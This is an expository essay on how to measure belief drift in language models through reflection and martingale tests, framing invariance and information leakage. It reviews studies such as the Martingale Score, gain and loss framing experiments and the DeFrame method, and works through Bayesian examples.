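Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, keeps the principle but reinterprets violations of it. On this view, a Dutch book shows that something is wrong with how a reasoner updates, but she need not fix the fault by changing her present credence. In the usual example, Ulysses foresees that the Sirens' song will derange him. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' cases resembled this one. Ulysses violates Reflection, which Huttegger considers the right result because the beliefs Ulysses will form while listening will not come from learning. The same goes for the drinker at midnight. Huttegger also counts forgetting as a failure of epistemic rationality, even if it is perfectly reasonable to put up with it. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, instead adds a separate, backward-looking principle for forgetting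 and other changes for the worse.

In a later book chapter, *Reflection* (2017), Huttegger argues that all the counterexamples involve some influence on belief other than learning, and that rationality requires Reflection for learning events. He derives the principle separately from Dutch books, from the aim of accurate credences, and from the idea that a reasoner should never expect learning to make its decisions worse. These derivations are his defence against the objection that his argument could look circular, as if "learning" just meant whatever satisfies Reflection.

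The earlier bet on the drug, which wins two points or loses one, illustrates the argument from decisions. A model at 0.30 declines the bet and scores nothing. If it reads the trial report first, it will accept after a favourable result, which raises its expected score to 0.24 × 2 − 0.14 × 1 = 0.34. Suppose the model instead reads one of two invented stories, chosen by a coin toss. A vivid story about a cured patient would take it to 0.50, and one about a harmed patient would take it to 0.10. After the first story, the model accepts a bet that, at its original probability of 0.30, is worth 0.30 × 2 − 0.70 × 1 = −0.10. This happens half the time, so reading a story lowers its expected score by 0.05 points, and a model that knew its own habits would give up some points to avoid the stories.

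The coherence view is useful for testing drift because it doesn't require anyone to specify what the model learned. Huttegger's argument covers "black-box" learning, in which the reasoner cannot describe the input and only the credences before and after are available. The condition Huttegger found for superconditioning a whole set of shifts is a general form of Reflection.

### Letting a model predict its own data

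An early test of language models computed the expectation from the model's own predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, describe a trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have been observed. A model can predict another patient's outcome directly, or it can first generate results for some of the unobserved patients, add them to the prompt, and then predict. The generated results give the model no new information, so over many repetitions the average prediction should be the same as the direct one.

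In three experiments with simple artificial data, Falck and colleagues found violations of this condition in models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The condition held over short runs of data the model invented, but the predictions drifted over longer runs. They call this "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its opinion on average merely by querying itself. Those models are now old, and the result applies to data whose order does not matter, such as coin flips or patients in a trial. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a similar condition to a model's successive answers to one question.

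### The Martingale Score

Most questions do not come with a sequence of coin flips. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a test that needs only a model's credences before and after it reasons about each of many questions. They fit a straight line,

change in credence = *M* × prior credence + constant + error,

and the slope *M* is the score. If the martingale condition holds, the prior credence does not predict the change and *M* is zero. If *M* is positive, high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative *M* means that credences tend to move back towards the middle.

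The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments to their views), and paper acceptance decisions. For the acceptance decisions, the model acted as area chair of a machine learning conference and saw each paper's abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given a prompt encouraging self-criticism, a prompt to argue only for their existing belief, or neither.

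With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. At 0.037, two credences that start 50 points apart move about 2 points further apart with each reasoning step, and at 0.103 they move about 5 points. Asking for self-criticism made little difference (an average of 0.072, against 0.075 with no prompt). In debates about forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero.

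The three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning are odd because they all came from paper acceptance under the prompt to defend the existing belief, where entrenchment should have been strongest. Either that instruction backfired or the score also measured something else.

He and colleagues also compared the Martingale Score with the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to a worse one. They did not establish the link for paper acceptance, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to be a good standard. Even for forecasting, the link is only a correlation across set-ups. The prompts barely changed the average Martingale Score, so the study offers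 little evidence that reducing entrenchment would improve a model's forecasts.

The study's measure of belief is a bigger worry. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score tracks how the reasoning changed a reader's belief. Two human evaluators who did the same task agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each). Different readers therefore probably draw similar conclusions from the text, but this does not show that the reasoning model held those beliefs.

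### Noise in the measured prior

Random error in the measured credences also biases the slope. Suppose the judge reads a prior of 0.50 as 0.60. If the model does not change its mind and the judge reads the next credence correctly, the credence seems to have fallen by 0.10. If the judge reads the prior as too low, the credence seems to rise. Across many questions, high measured priors therefore tend to be followed by lower measurements, and low ones by higher measurements, even if the model's actual credences never change.

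Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this bias. If the errors average zero, have variance σ² and are independent from one measurement to the next, then in a large sample

measured slope = [Cov(true change, true prior) − σ²] / [Var(true prior) + σ²].

For a perfect Bayesian, the covariance is zero and the slope comes out as −σ²/[Var(true prior) + σ²]. If true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors one of 0.10, this is −0.01/0.0725, or about −0.14, which is larger in size than any of the domain averages that He and colleagues reported. (Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the problem while searching for bugs, although the fix it proposed was not enough.)

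Noise of this kind cannot have produced the positive scores, and if it was present, the true slopes were higher. Noise alone could account for the mildly negative scores in the forecasting debates. But the judge filled in all the steps of a problem in one response, so its errors were probably not independent. If it made the same error before and after a step, the error would cancel out of the change and most of the bias would disappear. A systematic error could even raise the slope. If the judge gave cautious estimates before it had seen any reasoning and more definite ones afterwards, the slope would be positive whatever the model believed.

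Akke and colleagues correct for independent noise by using the credence measured one step earlier, whose error does not enter into the current change:

corrected slope = Cov(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁) / Cov(*p*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁).

They tested the correction on a simulated perfect Bayesian with noisy measurements. The ordinary slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicted, and the corrected slope was 0.002. The correction requires at least three successive measurements.

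They then applied the corrected measure to five models that were choosing experiments in chemistry and biology, such as which ligand or temperature to try next. The slope was negative at every step, meaning the models overreacted to new results, most of all to the first batch. He and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, but their models received no new data while reasoning. A model may well keep its first opinion too long when it has only its own reasoning, and abandon that opinion too quickly when measurements arrive.

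### Drift that passes the test

The two invented stories about patients move the model's credence from 0.30 to either 0.50 or 0.10, with equal probability. The expected change is zero, so the expectation form of Reflection holds even though the stories give the model no evidence about the drug. If similar stories move other credences up or down by 0.2 with equal probability, the Martingale Score is also zero.

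A uniform shift in credences also passes the test. Suppose florid prose raises every credence by 0.10. The change is predictable, so it violates the martingale condition, but it appears only in the constant of the fitted line and leaves the slope at zero. Experimenters should therefore report the constant along with the slope. This matters more for framing than for the entrenchment that He and colleagues studied, because a persuasive style may well move all credences in the same direction.

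The conditional form of Reflection detects the stories' effect. Given that the model will be at 0.50 after reading one, the claim about the drug still has a probability of only 0.30, because a coin flip chose the story. To use this form, an experimenter must either elicit the model's credence conditional on its own later credence or check the later credences against the truth. If the model's original credences were accurate, then among many claims that stories had moved from 0.30 to 0.50, only about 30% would be true.

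Even the conditional form can miss drift when errors cancel, a case Briggs calls a lucky coincidence. Suppose a model gives the drug a 0.50 probability of working after reading either a strong report in plain prose, which supports 0.60, or a weak report in florid prose, which supports 0.40. If the two reports are equally likely, the probability that the drug works, given that the model is at 0.50, is also 0.50. The model satisfies Reflection at that value even though it misjudged both reports because of their style.

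The test is harder to pass over long sequences. If credences form a martingale that starts at *p*, the expected total of their squared changes cannot exceed *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for a start of 0.30. Each push of 0.2 adds 0.04 to that total, so there can be only about five on average. If the stories keep moving the model by that much, its credence must eventually start to fall back predictably. Akke and colleagues also use a test based on this accounting, from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, which compares total squared movement with the reduction in uncertainty. The two should be equal on average, but their models moved too much by this measure too.

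### Predictable to whom?

Someone who has seen a favourable trial report can predict that the model's credence will rise when it reads the report. This does not make the model irrational, since Reflection concerns what a reasoner can predict from its own beliefs. The test by Falck and colleagues respects this restriction because the model supplies both the predictions and the invented data. The Martingale Score respects it only in part, because the model has access to its prior credence, but the experimenter also knows how credences of that size changed across hundreds of other questions.

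Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.60 to each of 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and 0.40 to each of another 100, of which 20 are true. It then consults a reliable reference work that settles all of them and conditionalizes perfectly. Its average credence rises from 0.60 to 0.80 in the first group and falls from 0.40 to 0.20 in the second. The Martingale Score is 0.40/0.20 = 2, which indicates enormous "entrenchment", even though the model gave up every belief the reference work contradicted and its only fault was that its first answers were too cautious.

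Priors that are too confident have the opposite effect, so they might explain some of the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found. A model that is overconfident in its chemical knowledge will have to become less confident when the first results come in. However, the overreaction was similar when the experimenters removed all chemical information from the prompt, which left the models much less to be overconfident about.

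The positive scores could be harmless if models start with hedged answers and reasoning rightly makes them more definite. In that case, set-ups with higher scores should also produce more accurate forecasts. He and colleagues found that they produced less accurate ones, so entrenchment is the better explanation for forecasting. On r/ChangeMyView, where the scores were highest, there are no correct answers to check against, and the slope alone cannot show whether the models were entrenching their initial views or moving from a hedged answer to a justified conclusion.

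## The invariance view: same content, same belief

On the invariance view, two descriptions of the same facts should leave a reader with the same belief. If a model gives the drug a credence of 0.63 after reading that 80 of 100 patients recovered, and 0.55 after reading that 20 of 100 did not, at most one of those credences can be right. An experimenter can detect this inconsistency without knowing how strong the evidence is or how the model's credences change over time. The comparison also detects a persuasive style that raises every credence by the same amount, which the slope of the Martingale Score misses.

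A model that answers 0.50 to every question passes the test, so passing proves little. Failing is more informative, but only if the two texts have the same content, which is open to doubt in much of the research on framing in language models.

### Description invariance and extensionality

The view has two sources, the theory of choice and the logic of belief. In choice theory the principle is description invariance, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous by showing how often people seem to violate it. The simplest version in Fisher's *Description invariance* (2023) is that an agent evaluates any given object in the same way under alternative descriptions. Someone who knows that "Cicero" and "Tully" are names for the same Roman cannot coherently rate Cicero a better orator than Tully.

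A bookmaker can profit from this inconsistency in credences. Suppose the model's credence that the drug works is 0.55 in a conversation with the loss wording and 0.63 in one with the gain wording. The bookmaker buys a ticket that pays $100 if the drug works from the model for $55 in the first conversation, sells it back for $63 in the second, and keeps $8 whether or not the drug works.

The other source is a theory of belief revision known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It deals with beliefs that a reasoner simply holds or does not hold, without degrees. If K is the set of beliefs held now and K \* *p* is the set after revising K to include *p*, the postulate of extensionality is:

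if *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, then K \* *p* = K \* *q*.

Probability theory has the same property. Logically equivalent propositions have the same probability, so conditioning on either one gives the same posterior. A Bayesian therefore accepts extensionality for the content of a report, but can add that the speaker's choice of wording may also be evidence.

Extensionality covers fewer cases than description invariance. "Cicero spoke" and "Tully spoke" are not logically equivalent, because connecting them requires the historical fact that Cicero and Tully were the same man. Even the two sentences about recovery are equivalent only if the numbers are meant exactly. If 85 of 100 patients recovered, a doctor who says that 80 recovered has arguably told the truth, but it is false that 20 did not recover.

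### The disease problem

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, from 1981, participants imagined that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read these options:

- 200 people will be saved.
- With probability 1/3 all 600 people will be saved, and with probability 2/3 none of them will be.

The other group read these:

- 400 people will die.
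- With probability 1/3 nobody will die, and with probability 2/3 all 600 people will.

In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. In the Many Labs project of 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated the problem with about 6,000 participants in 36 samples and found the same effect at roughly half its original size.

Whether the participants were irrational depends on how they read the numbers. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. Fisher reports that Mandel (2014) found a link between such readings and framing effects. But she also cites studies indicating that these readings cannot explain the whole effect, including one by Simmons and Nelson (2013) that added the word "exactly".

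### Framing a choice and framing a belief

The two groups in the disease problem preferred different options, but they need not have disagreed about what would happen, because the problem gives every participant the probabilities. Most framing studies likewise measure choices, which are a poor guide to credence.

The earlier bet on the drug wins two points or loses one, so it is worth accepting at any credence above one third. A new wording that lowers a model's credence from 0.35 to 0.32 changes its choice, while one that lowers it from 0.90 to 0.40 does not. The choice can also change when the credence stays the same. If loss wording makes the model treat a lost point as twice as bad, it needs a credence above one half to accept, so a model at 0.40 would switch from accepting to declining. That switch may be a fault, but the model's belief about the drug has not drifted.

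*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying belief by measuring opinions before and after people read new arguments. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Each participant rated their agreement with either a positive statement, such as "Penalty shootouts are a good way to determine the winners of football matches", or the same statement with "bad" in place of "good". They then read three Reddit comments and rated the statement again.

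On shootouts and weight-loss drugs, people who saw the positive statement initially expressed more support. For all three topics, the statement's wording had no significant effect on how far opinions moved after the comments. In Bayesian terms, the wording seems to have affected the stated prior but not the response to evidence, although a non-significant result cannot rule out a small effect.

The paired statements are not exact opposites. Someone who finds shootouts mediocre can reject both "good" and "bad", and someone who wants a basic income for only some people can reject both the statement that everyone should receive one and the statement that there should be none. However, this flaw cannot explain the result. Pohl and colleagues reversed the scores for the negative statements, so people who rejected both would have looked *less* supportive after the positive wording, but participants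 looked more supportive. A general tendency to agree with any statement presented fits better.

Pohl and colleagues also gave six language models each participant's profile and actual initial opinion and asked them to simulate the update. In three models, framing affected the update on at least one topic. On basic income, Gemini 3 Flash lowered its simulated support by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the prompt contained the positive statement and by 0.05 when it contained the negative one. The human participants moved by 0.43 and 0.36, respectively. Because the models were predicting other people's opinions, the difference may reflect mistaken predictions of how people react rather than a change in the models' own answers.

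Choices can also hide a framing effect. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, chooses among fixed options and gives each a probability instead of writing text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested it on a classic framing problem and an edited version, wording each in terms of gains and of losses and presenting the options in both orders. In the classic problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 responses to the gains wording and 97% of responses to the losses wording. Its choices were far steadier than those of the 1981 participants, but the average probability it gave the risky option was 34 percentage points higher with losses than with gains.

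In the edited problem, Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times, and the loss wording *lowered* the probability of the risky option by about 11 points. Loss aversion like the human participants' would not predict this reversal, and with only one scenario of each type, it is hard to say what would. Imperatrice and colleagues say the consequences are the same in both framings, but readers cannot check this in the paper because it does not include the wording.

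These probabilities represent how strongly Jev favours each answer, and are not credences about the disease either. They can still matter because software may act on them. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically when the probability is at least 80%. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a human even though Jev's preferred answer had not changed.

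### Checking that the versions are equivalent

For the cleanest recent test of gain and loss wording, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios asking for advice about health, money, careers and legal disputes, such as whether to put $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. Each scenario came with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. The gain version gave the chance that the action would lead to a good outcome, and the loss version gave the chance that it would not. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

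Models gave different answers to the two versions in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for a large Qwen model to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.6% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. Models also rated the action 0.29 points riskier on a five-point scale after the loss wording, and the gap was largest when success was least likely.

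Random variation accounts for little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same version disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for answers to different versions.

If the percentages are exact, the two versions are equivalent, because a 60% chance of success is a 40% chance of no success. If a model read them as minimums, different answers could be justified. "At least a 40% chance that it will not succeed" allows for a higher chance of failure, and the models did become more cautious. But people seldom use a single stated probability as a minimum, so this reading seems less natural here than in a sentence about how many patients recovered.

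The effect was much larger in a test whose two versions are less clearly equivalent. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to vote in an imaginary election in which voters for option B die if too few people choose it. Each model answered each version 20 times. Models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first version and 68.8% to the second.

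Wang and Zhang call the versions logically equivalent. The table below compares what each one tells the voter, leaving aside an exact tie.

| Your vote and the result | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, and A gets a majority | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose A, and B gets a majority | You survive | You survive |
| You choose B, and A gets a majority | You die | You die |
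| You choose B, and B gets a majority | Not stated | You survive |

A sensible reader will fill both gaps with "you survive", which makes the versions match. But the first version omits the good news about B, the second omits that A is always safe, and both omissions push the choice in the direction that Wang and Zhang observed. Their result therefore mixes the effect of wording with the effect of omitting information.

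Reasoning seems to fill in some of what is missing. The share of responses choosing B rose from 5% in the first version to 81% in the second among those without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25% among those with it. This comparison was exploratory, and the two groups of responses may differ in other ways.

In the election, whether it is worth voting for B to protect others also depends on how many other people will vote for B. If everyone reads the same text, and the second version makes B look like the natural choice, a voter has reason to expect more votes for B. The new wording could then justify changing one's beliefs about the other voters, even if both versions had filled every cell of the table.

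*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and robotics, with many questions about each that differ in more than wording. In one case, a user wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the correct category is "courts". Some of the questions are of the form "Is this a courts question?" and others "Is this a consumer question?" Some add a premise, such as "Given the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently".

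Nine open models did better on multiple-choice questions that named the right category (about 70 to 90% correct) than on neutral ones (55 to 62%), and most did worse when the question named a wrong category. But asking whether a case belongs under "courts" and asking whether it belongs under "consumer" are different questions with different correct answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the errors to false presuppositions in the questions. People usually believe what their questions presuppose, so a model that gives a presupposition some weight is responding to a claim as well as to phrasing. It should still reject the claim when the facts contradict it.

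Other pairs in the benchmark are closer to pure rewording, such as "Is this A?" and "This is A, right?" The negated questions are less clear. In reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?", a bare "No" could mean either that it isn't a courts question or that it is.

Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no question about even one case correctly. Each case has at least 54 such questions, and a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. The models in the study were right just 52 to 61% of the time on average, so the result reflects their accuracy and the strictness of the score more than their sensitivity to framing.

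### Making the answers agree

Developers have adopted invariance as a goal, at least for matters of fact. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The website Techyes reports that the company's guidelines call for ChatGPT's factual answers to stay the same however a user words the question. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A rule about factual answers would cover a model's credence that a drug works, but it would not clearly cover a recommendation to take the drug.

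The most effective remedy in Zhang and colleagues' study was to state both probabilities in every prompt, which cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. The remaining 6.7% is close to the rate at which the models gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. With this remedy, the gain and loss versions contain the same sentence about probability, so it removes the difference in wording without making the model less sensitive to it. It is still useful to anyone who can convert users' questions automatically.

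Telling a model to ignore framing is a better test of it than changing the wording. Zhang and colleagues kept the original wording and told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing, but answers still changed in 22.8% of cases.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had models do more of the work themselves. Their method targets social bias and takes four calls to the model for each question:

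1. The model answers the question as it stands.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing, turning positive into negative or the reverse.
3. It compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly and consistently.
4. It revises its first answer in line with the guideline.

Lim and colleagues define framing disparity as a model's bias score on positively framed questions minus its score on negatively framed ones. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, the method reduced the size of this disparity by 92% and overall bias by 93%, averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

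Not all of their framings are equivalent. Their opening example pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", and a person could believe either without the other. This doesn't matter on BBQ, because its scenarios give no grounds for choosing between two people, so the right answer is "Unknown" whether the question is flattering or unflattering. Experimenters can avoid the need for equivalent framings by asking different questions that the evidence doesn't answer. But a model can also get a perfect score on such questions by always answering "Unknown".

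It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from considering the opposite framing. Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a test of harmful replies, the gap between framings was 3.1 percentage points at first, 2.4 when the model revised its answer, 1.9 when it was also given a guideline, and 1.7 with the full method, which adds the opposite framing. But on BBQ's questions about disability, considering the opposite framing cut the remaining disparity from 3.4 to 0.2.

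### Recognising the equivalence

People can be expected to treat two descriptions alike only if they realise that both describe the same thing. Fisher builds this condition into the principle. Suppose a student admires Cicero's speeches but is unimpressed by Tully's, and doesn't know that they are the same man. He is missing a fact, but his ratings are coherent.

But not knowing that two descriptions refer to the same object isn't enough to excuse evaluating them differently. In Fisher's other example, a customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. If she would rate its fit higher when asked "How about the Givenchy one?", she is being a snob, because the brand has no bearing on how a dress she has just worn fits her. For Fisher, different evaluations are coherent only if the agent does not know that the descriptions share an object, thinks they might refer to things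 with different properties, and those properties would justify the difference. She adds a parallel exception for what a description conveys about its context. Coherence therefore depends on how the agent interprets the descriptions at the time.

Extensionality requires the same revision for any two logically equivalent inputs, even if proving the equivalence would take a thousand pages. This is a defensible standard for an ideal reasoner, but no person or model could meet it.

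In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman proposed a middle course, in which two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the decision maker would, on reflection, regard them as describing the same problem. People often stop judging the two versions differently once they have seen both. Fisher objects that seeing the versions side by side may change how people read each one. Someone who took "made 40% of his shots" to mean at least 40% may switch to an exact reading when "missed 60%" appears next to it, even though the first reading may have been reasonable when the phrase appeared on its own.

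Applying Fisher's condition to language models has an awkward result. The same shift in advice would count as excusable ignorance in a weak model that cannot work out that a 40% chance of failure is a 60% chance of success, but as drift in a strong model that can. That may be correct for judging rationality, but a user who receives worse advice because of how they phrased a question has the same complaint in either case.

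It is also unclear who or what has to do the recognising. A model usually sees only one version in a conversation, so the conflicting judgments occur in separate conversations that share the same weights. One could argue that the norm applies only within each conversation, just as two people who disagree need not be incoherent. But the weights fix in advance how the model will respond to each wording, so the two answers are more like one person's policy than two people's opinions, and the bookmaker with the $100 ticket can collect from whoever runs the model.

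The shifts in Zhang and colleagues' study are probably not caused mainly by models failing to recognise that the two wordings are equivalent. GPT-5 can easily subtract 40 from 100, and most of the effect remained in the three models that were explicitly told to do the subtraction. A direct check would be to ask each model, after it has given its advice, what it took the chance of success to be. If it answers "exactly 60%" after both wordings but has recommended different actions, neither ignorance of the equivalence nor reading the percentage as a minimum can excuse the difference. That result would also show that the wording changed the model's advice but not its credence.

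## The information view: wording can itself be evidence

On the information view, a writer's choice of wording can be evidence. Someone who reads that 80 of 100 patients recovered learns the result and also that the writer chose to count recoveries rather than failures. If writers tend to count recoveries when a treatment has done better than they expected, and failures when it has done worse, then "80 of 100 patients recovered" is more favorable evidence about the treatment than "20 of 100 did not recover", even though each sentence implies the other. Psychologists use the term "information leakage" for what such a choice reveals to the reader. A model that responds to this information may not be making a mistake.

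### Information equivalence

Two sentences are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that a framing effect between two such sentences is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

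The postulate of extensionality allows two logically equivalent remarks to change a listener's beliefs differently. A defender of description invariance might object that equivalent sentences have the same consequences, so a reader can infer the same things from either. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie accept this about the sentences, but point out that a listener never receives a bare proposition. The listener learns that the speaker *said* "80 recovered", which is not equivalent to the speaker having said "20 did not recover".

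The Bayesian argument is short. Suppose a speaker must use either wording A or wording B, and C is some background condition, such as the result's being better than expected. If the speaker is more likely to use A when C is true,

P(says A | C) > P(says A | not C),

then "says A" has a likelihood ratio above 1 for C, and "says B" has one below 1. For a listener who was unsure about C,

P(C | says A) > P(C) > P(C | says B).

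### The half-full glass

The best-studied condition of this kind involves a reference point, which is the earlier, expected or usual level of the thing described. According to the reference-point hypothesis, speakers prefer to mention whichever quantity is above its reference point, and listeners recognize this preference. For example, people are more likely to call a glass at the halfway mark "half full" after watching it being filled from empty than after watching it being drained from full.

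Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, asked 200 people in Japan to imagine a 500 ml glass that now held 250 ml of water. "Half full" seemed the more natural description to 40% of those who imagined that the glass had been empty ten minutes earlier, and to 21% of those who imagined that it had been full. For the hypothesis that the glass started empty, the likelihood ratios are

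"half full": 0.40/0.21 = 1.9

"half empty": 0.60/0.79 = 0.76.

If a listener initially thinks the glass is equally likely to have started empty or full, hearing "half full" should raise their confidence that it started empty to 66%, and hearing "half empty" should lower it to 43%.

"Half full" is the stronger signal in these data because fewer people used it. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite habit in earlier experiments, where speakers usually described containers by how full they were, so "half empty" was more informative. How strongly a wording counts as evidence depends on the habits of the people who use it, so a model that reads several languages may need a different likelihood ratio for the same phrase in each.

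The same arithmetic applies to the drug. Suppose, using invented figures, that writers describing trials with this result report recoveries rather than failures 60% of the time when the drug works and 50% of the time when it does not. The recovery wording then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.50, or 1.2, and the failure wording has a ratio of 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. A model that starts with a 0.63 probability that the drug works should move to 0.67 after the recovery wording and 0.58 after the failure wording, a gap of about 9 points. If writers have only these two options and one wording raises the probability, the other must lower it. A model that rose above 0.63 whichever wording it saw would therefore be responding to something other than leaked information.

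The bookmaker can still profit by buying a ticket from the model after the loss wording and selling it back after the gain wording, but only if he controls which wording the model sees. Wording that someone chose to move a price gives no information about the drug, so the model would be wrong to treat it as evidence.

### What the wording reveals, and about whom

Speakers can leak information without meaning to. In a second experiment, Honda and colleagues showed people a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then asked them to describe a picture of a half-filled one. After the nearly empty glass, 52% chose "half full", compared with 33% after the nearly full one. Nobody who chose as predicted gave the first picture as a reason. But a listener who correctly interpreted the choice would learn only which picture the speaker had just seen.

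Wording is more useful as evidence when the speaker knows something relevant. Sher and McKenzie had people describe a research team to a manager. Some had read that the team was superb and others that it was incompetent, but its rate of successful projects was the same in both cases. People who had read that the team was superb were more likely to report its successes instead of its failures, so a manager would have been right to take the positive wording as a recommendation.

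Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied a case in which the speaker may have no extra information to convey. They gave 597 people a news report about research showing that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys sound like the standard, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. Participants then chose which group was naturally more skilled. Most named the comparison as an influence on their answer, and 51% of these people chose boys after the first version, compared with 29% after the second. Among the rest, the figures were 77% and 35%.

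Participants who were better at working out what a writer's word order implied were also more likely to choose the group it favoured, so the effect seems to come partly from competent reading. But the research had found no difference, and the word order shows at most what the journalist took for granted, so a reader can interpret it correctly and still have no good reason to think boys are better at maths. A defence of a framing effect on belief therefore has to show both that the wording is evidence of what the speaker thinks and that the speaker's opinion is evidence about the world.

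### When the listener already knows

If a framing effect comes from an inference about the reference point, it should shrink when the listener already knows the reference point. McKenzie and colleagues describe a test of this explanation by Leong and others in 2017. People rated a basketball player as more valuable when told he "made 40% of his shots" than when told he "missed 60%". A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and their estimates were lower after "made". A third group read the player's complete record, made and missed, together with one of those estimates. Their ratings showed a similar gap even though the record wasn't framed, so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect.

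In a follow-up experiment, people who knew more about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect. A medical example swayed them as much as anyone, so they were not immune to framing in general. If the same holds for the drug, the choice between reporting recoveries and failures should matter most when a report omits the usual recovery rate, and less when it also gives the result on placebo, because the reader then has less to infer.

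Language models show a cruder version of this pattern with anchors, which are numbers seen before estimating a quantity. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measures the effect of anchors on an index where 0 means no influence and 1 means the answer follows the anchor completely. The paper reports a median of 0 for the open model gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The human figure is about 0.49. Relying on an anchor can be sensible when one knows nothing else, but nearly copying it is sensible only if its source is trustworthy. The experiment did not include questions on which the model had partial knowledge, where rational use of a hint would be easiest to tell from bias.

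### Do people want to be invariant?

Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by showing people the arguments.

In one experiment, participants considered a doctor who could tell a patient either that 80% of those treated were cured or that 20% remained sick. A pie chart showed participants that the two statements were equivalent. They then read an argument that the patient should ignore the wording because the outcome is the same, an argument that the wording may convey the doctor's opinion, both arguments, or neither. Just over half of all participants thought being influenced by the wording would be in the patient's interest, and the arguments made no significant difference.

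Another experiment measured participants' beliefs about how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market. They rated it after reading "85% lean" and again after reading "15% fat". The ratings differed for 45% of them. When they saw the descriptions side by side, 15% changed their answers, mostly to make them match. After they read arguments for and against invariance, only 2% changed their answers. The average rating of how reasonable it was to treat the descriptions differently rose from 4.7 to 5.4 on an 11-point scale, still slightly below the midpoint.

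McKenzie and colleagues' experiments weaken the claim that people see their own framing effects as errors once someone explains the principle. However, people's agreement with an inference doesn't make it valid. McKenzie and colleagues also caution that their results may depend on how they worded the arguments, and they note that Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got rather different results with another method.

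### Frames that bring out different reasons

The disease problem is harder for the information view to explain. Each version describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, so the view has to explain why "saved" would recommend the certain programme over the gamble. Sher and McKenzie found a hint of an explanation. When people described the programmes in their own way, 81% of those who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But people mostly described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas each version of the original problem uses only one. In 2025 McKenzie and colleagues still considered the case for leakage in such choices unproven.

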